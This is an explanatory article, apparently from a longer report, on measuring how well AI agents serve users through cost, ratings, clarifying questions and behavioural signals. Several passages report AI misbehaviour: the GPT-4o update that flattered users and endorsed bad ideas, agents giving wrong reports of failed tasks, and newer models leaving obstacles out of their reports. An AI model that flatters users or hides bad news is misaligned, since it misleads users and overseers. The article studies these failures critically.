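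Imai and colleagues applied this to sessions in which people worked with agents built on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and to 42 sessions in which students used GPT-5.1 to analyse data and make a chart. Among the travel plans with the top quality score, the highest cost was 70.6 times the lowest (60,324 versus 854). These are the two most extreme sessions, so the typical difference is much smaller, but cost also varied widely in the other tasks.

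Longer sessions produced better work on some tasks and worse work on others:

| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Write the related-work section of a research paper | +0.55 |
| Plan a trip | +0.27 |
| Analyse a table of data | −0.13 |
| Test a hypothesis and make a chart | −0.48 |

An evaluator who penalised all long conversations would mark down useful work. A writer who keeps asking for more papers may get a fuller review, and in teaching, students often learn least from the quickest conversations. But a student who is still debugging a chart after an hour is probably stuck.

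Tokens are only a rough measure of effort because they leave out the time a user spends checking whether an answer is true, which may be the hardest part. But the ranking of sessions stayed similar when Imai and colleagues weighted the agent's tokens up to four times as heavily.

### Ratings and productivity

If ratings reflected productivity, people should give lower ratings to costly sessions than to cheap ones of the same quality. Imai and colleagues tested this with six kinds of rating:

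| Rating | Correlation with cost, at equal quality |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.24 |
| Communication | −0.14 |
| Speed | −0.07 |
| Quality of the outcome | −0.04 |
| Effectiveness | +0.13 |
| Confidence in the result | +0.41 |

Only overall satisfaction fell reliably as the students put in more effort. Their confidence rose, perhaps because people trust something they have worked hard on. Even their ratings of speed barely reflected how much they had read and written, much as the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

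All six ratings also correlated weakly at best with the quality score. The scoring model's scores correlated at about 0.7 with those of two researchers who used the same rubric, so the problem may be the rubric rather than the model. A travel plan needs flight numbers and a named restaurant for every meal to get a 5, but many travellers don't want every meal planned. We therefore can't tell whether users misjudged their plans or the rubric doesn't measure what they wanted.

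### When a question saves effort

A clarifying question costs the user a little effort now and may prevent a larger cost later. It is worth asking when:

chance that the agent's guess is wrong × effort of putting it right > effort of answering

If Ines needs 10 seconds to answer a question and 20 minutes to undo a booking on the wrong day, the agent should ask about the day unless it is more than 99 per cent sure. If she can change her seat in 20 seconds, it should ask about the seat only when its guess is more likely wrong than right. If she chose a window seat on her last twenty flights, it shouldn't ask about the seat.

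Imai and colleagues found that agents asked a probing question in 44 per cent of their turns in the most productive quarter of sessions, and in 27 per cent in the least productive quarter. This is weaker evidence that asking helps than it looks, because agents asked 1.81 such questions per session in both groups. The rates differ because the productive sessions were shorter. Short sessions count as productive by definition, so the rate would have been higher in them even if the questions achieved nothing.

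Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, ran an experiment that gives better evidence. An agent operates a simulated iPhone for an invented user and gets a record of 3,051 things that user has done. The 130 requests are all incomplete, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can work out the restaurant from the record, so asking about it wastes the user's time. It has to ask for the time and the number of guests, because nothing in the record settles them. Two measures separate these cases:

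recall = details obtained that only the user knew / all details that only the user knew

precision = details obtained that only the user knew / all requests for information

Left to themselves, the agents asked far too few questions. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, carried out 91.6 per cent of the required actions but completed only 47.7 per cent of the tasks correctly. It asked for fewer than half of the details it couldn't have known. Some agents considered asking but decided to guess instead. Others accepted whatever date the app had filled in, without recognizing that there was a choice to make.

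Ning and colleagues then had two of the models compare each request with the record and ask about any gaps before acting:

| | Claude Sonnet 5, normally | Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | Qwen3.8-27B, normally | Qwen3.8-27B, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

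Based on the percentages, Claude Sonnet 5's unnecessary requests rose from about 19 to about 130 over the whole test, and it completed 19 more tasks. That is roughly six extra unnecessary requests for each additional completed task, compared with between three and four for Qwen. Most people would accept the extra questions to avoid booking the wrong flight, but perhaps not for something as minor as a playlist. The simulated user answered every question, so the experiment can't show when a real user would lose patience.

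Requiring an agent to ask a question is not enough to improve task completion. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) required GPT-6 Astra to ask a simulated user at least one question before acting on a website. Its task completion on requests in the user's own words stayed about the same, at 42.1 per cent with the requirement and 43.4 per cent without it. When the agents in that study asked questions without being required to, only 24 per cent of the questions were about something the user had left out. Ning and colleagues' agents did better, probably because they first had to look for what was missing.

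### Ratings from working programmers

The studies so far use set tasks or simulated users. For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2026), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues collected ratings from people doing their own work with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, the user saw a prompt in the chat window to rate it from one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people.

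The platform randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. Each comparison ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per version. One comparison changed the underlying model, another showed users the agent's plan, and a third altered how soon the agent summarised older messages. The model comparison had two rounds because GPT-5 came out after the first.

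Users rated only about 5 per cent of sessions, 1,747 in all, and gave an average of 4.07 stars. So few ratings leave a wide margin of error, which Chen and colleagues try to narrow by predicting how users would have rated the other sessions.

The models predict user ratings from 15 features of a session, including the tone and number of the user's messages, whether the agent misunderstood the request, and whether anyone pushed the code (sent it to the project's shared copy). The best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. Three language models that read the whole session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23, and predicted lower ratings than users gave.

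Even poor predictions can help if the evaluator uses them only to adjust the real ratings. For each version of the agent, the estimate of average satisfaction is:

estimate = *Y* + λ × (*F*ᵤ − *F*ᵣ)

*Y* is the average real rating, *F*ᵤ is the average prediction for unrated sessions, and *F*ᵣ is the average prediction for rated ones. Suppose 150 users gave an average of 4.0 stars, and λ is 0.5. The model predicts an average of 4.1 for those sessions and 3.9 for 3,000 unrated ones. The estimate is 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.9 − 4.1) = 3.9. It is lower than the average real rating because the model predicts slightly higher ratings for the rated sessions than for the unrated ones.

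If the model always predicts half a star too much, the error appears in both *F*ᵤ and *F*ᵣ and cancels out. The value of λ depends on how closely predictions follow ratings. At zero, the estimate is just the average real rating. The effect of a change is the difference between the two versions' estimates:

| Change | Effect from real ratings alone | Effect with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
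| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Changing the memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals. Predictions narrowed them by about 40 per cent on average, and by 69 per cent for the plan.

That is much more than the method should deliver with such weak predictions. In theory, the width of the interval shrinks by a factor of:

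√(1 − *r*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*))

Here *r* is the correlation between predictions and ratings, *n* is the number of rated sessions and *N* is the number of unrated ones. With a correlation of 0.29 and twenty unrated sessions for each rated one, the interval should shrink by only 4 per cent. A 40 per cent reduction needs a correlation of about 0.8. Chen and colleagues used one prediction model for all the comparisons. If they had trained it on the same rated sessions, its predictions would fit those ratings far better than new ones, and the intervals would be too narrow.

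It is therefore safer to rely on the real ratings alone. In those ratings, the only result clearly different from zero is that users were less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Better on benchmarks, less popular with users

GPT-5 had the higher score on six of seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues matched with the kinds of work people brought to the agent. Yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds. A positive number in this table means that GPT-5 did better:

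| Kind of work | Users' ratings | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing automatic build and test runs | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing problems with a vague description | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research on the web | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing a program from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

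The conflict between benchmarks and real use is clearest when the task is to write a program from scratch. A benchmark gives the agent a full specification, but a person who wants a new program often decides what it should do while watching the agent build it.

Chen and colleagues also report a weak negative correlation between the two columns, which they print as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the figures in the table give about +0.3. With only seven pairs, none of these values is distinguishable from zero, so the study doesn't establish that users like a model less when its benchmark scores are higher.

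The individual rows are also uncertain, because some are based on as few as 35 ratings. With 35 ratings per model, the margin of error would be roughly 14 per cent of the average rating, and only the first and last rows exceed that. The count of four out of seven could therefore easily have been three or five.

Chen and colleagues suggest that users gave up on GPT-5 sooner than on Claude. In rated sessions, users sent GPT-5 an average of 13.5 messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude, and pushed code in 45 per cent of sessions, compared with 61 per cent for Claude. Fewer messages could also mean that GPT-5 needed less correction, and its sessions did have fewer signs of misunderstood requests and unfinished work. But a language model looked for those signs in users' messages, so it would miss users who left without complaining. The lower rate of pushed code is better evidence that users gave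 up, since people usually push work they intend to keep. GPT-5 also ran at its high reasoning setting, so some users may have disliked the wait.

Both models date from 2025 and the study covers only one coding agent, so a buyer today can't use the study to choose a model. People who gave ratings sent noticeably more messages than people who didn't. The predictions can adjust for this difference, but not for differences that the 15 features miss.

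### Ratings before and after checking

The programmers gave their star ratings as soon as the agent stopped, before many of them could have used the code. Li and colleagues measured how much a rating changes once the user has seen the result. In their study, GPT-5.6-terra played 44 users, who asked nine agents to do things on copies of real websites, such as sending an email or booking a stay. The simulated user gave one rating from 1 to 5 after reading the agent's final message and another after seeing what had changed on the site.

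When the agent had failed, the average rating fell from 3.55 before checking to 2.39 afterwards. Before checking, the simulated users believed that 56 per cent of the failed tasks were done, compared with 27 per cent afterwards.

Part of this fall is artificial. Some users had asked the agent to write a draft and stop, while the original task required it to send the message. The agent obeyed, the automatic grader recorded a failure, and the simulated user, who still had the original task in its instructions, marked the agent down for not sending anything. Li and colleagues separate these cases for 343 runs in which the agent did worse than with the original wording of the task:

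| What happened | Runs | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped because the user had asked it to | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 |
| The agent failed and reported this accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| The agent failed and its report was wrong | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 |

Without the requested stops, the rating falls by about 0.8 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of checking. Agents with wrong reports were rated higher both before and after checking. They may have come closer to finishing the task, or the simulated users may still have partly believed the reports.

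These ratings come from a language model, and models tend to rate leniently when simulating users. Two people also rated a sample of the same results. Their scores matched the simulated user's exactly only 37 per cent of the time, but were within one point in nearly 80 per cent of cases. Real customers' ratings could fall by quite a different amount.

Success didn't guarantee a good rating either. When agents fully completed a task for one of the 44 users, they got the top rating in 62.7 per cent of runs, compared with 84.1 per cent with the original wording and no persona. One user, short of time, wanted a simple dinner from a shop's two-for-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, which met three of the four criteria, but the user gave it two out of five.

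An airline can avoid much of this problem by swapping its last two screens, so that the flight details appear before the request for a rating. If Ines sees "Your flight: Friday, 09:40" first, she will notice the mistake while the agent can still correct it.

### Flattery and missing bad news

Checking a reply doesn't help when the user likes it because it agrees with them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, a trial with a small share of users had suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off,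 but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

Ratings did more damage here than they do in an evaluation, where they may lead a company to choose the wrong model. Training on ratings can make the model itself worse while raising its ratings.

Experiments later that year confirmed that people rate flattering models highly. In two experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 1,604 people discuss personal conflicts with a model that took their side or one that didn't. The agreeable model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people also regarded agreeable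 chatbots as unbiased. Asking users whether the assistant was fair would therefore not have exposed the flattery.

An agent can also keep a user happy by leaving out bad news. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding product, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. Satisfaction scores can't reveal an omission the user doesn't know about, but an evaluator can remove a file and check whether the agent reports that it is missing.

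### What users do instead of rating

Since so few people rate anything, companies also look at behaviour. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant:

| Sign | Number |
|---|---|
| The user repeats the question | 10,337 |
| The user rephrases it | 4,773 |
| The user replies too soon to have read the answer | 756 |
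| The user complains | 199 |
| The user dismisses the answer | 187 |
| The user clicks "dislike" | 65 |

For each click on "dislike", there were more than 200 repeated or rephrased questions. But a click has a fairly clear meaning, whereas the other signs depend on the researchers' rules. For example, they count a reply as too soon if it comes in less than 30 seconds and less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. Any reply within 30 seconds to an answer of more than 200 characters therefore counts, even if the user found what they needed in the first line. To reduce such errors, the researchers had a language model check each case the rules flagged.

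Hong and colleagues also tested whether language models can tell from a conversation how the user reacted, using equal numbers of good and bad reactions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of 26 models, at 75.3 per cent, but it recognised only 61.5 per cent of the bad reactions. All 26 were too positive in judging users' reactions. A model that the researchers trained on about 17,000 real reactions recognised 72.4 per cent of the bad ones and 82.1 per cent of the good ones.

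The trained model is still not accurate enough to justify acting on single conversations. If 100 of an airline's 1,000 replies disappointed the customer, the model would find 72 of them and wrongly flag about 161 of the other 900, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right. The model is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent over thousands of conversations, as long as it makes the same errors with both.

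Scoring new replies with a model that has learned what people react well to is also risky. Hong and colleagues had models answer users who had just complained, and their trained model gave a good score to at most 12.8 per cent of the answers. They read the replies and found that the more successful models tended to acknowledge the complaint or make a joke, while the GPT models more often explained what had gone wrong. An agent trained to raise this score might learn to open with "You're right" even when the customer is mistaken about the 24-hour rule.

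### Corrections, departures and returns

Corrections aren't always a bad sign. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude website from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's software labelled the conversations and gave the researchers only grouped results. The software identified friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7 per cent of conversations. In 42 per cent of those, the user had left something out and the model then misread the request.

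When friction occurred, 78.7 per cent of users did something about it. Conversations ended productively 61.8 per cent of the time when the user directly repaired the misunderstanding, and 81.5 per cent of the time when the user challenged the model's reasoning. Rewording a request worked less well.

Conversations can also be long because the work is important. Those about high-stakes tasks, such as legal documents, averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. A company that treated every correction or long conversation as a failure would penalize some of its most useful conversations.

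Shao and colleagues have no satisfaction ratings to compare with these labels, and a language model assigned the label "productive". They tuned the instructions for each label on ten conversations until the model agreed with them on all ten, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. They also can't detect users who closed the chat and started again or went elsewhere, so they probably overestimate how common recovery is.

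Departures are hard to interpret in any case. For an airline, each of these signals has at least two explanations:

| Signal | If the customer is badly served | If the customer is well served |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the agent | It misread the date | She is refining her choice of flight |
| Leaves without replying | She has given up | She has what she needs |
| Comes back the next day | Her booking is still wrong | She wants to book another trip |
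| Never comes back | She has switched airlines | She flies once a year |

The airline can find out which explanation is usually right by comparing each signal with its reservation records. Suppose it checks 1,000 conversations and finds that 85 per cent of customers who never rephrased a request got the correct booking, but only 55 per cent of those who did. Rephrasing would then be a useful warning of a wrong booking, and the agent could offer to transfer the customer to a person after the second attempt. If the two rates are almost equal, the airline should ignore the signal, even when customers who rephrase sound annoyed.

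Ines never rephrased anything, and she gave a good rating. To find her, the airline has to search for conversations in which the agent offered a change, the customer never accepted it and the booking stayed the same. It can write to her that evening: "You are still booked for Friday. Do you want to move to Saturday for $30?"
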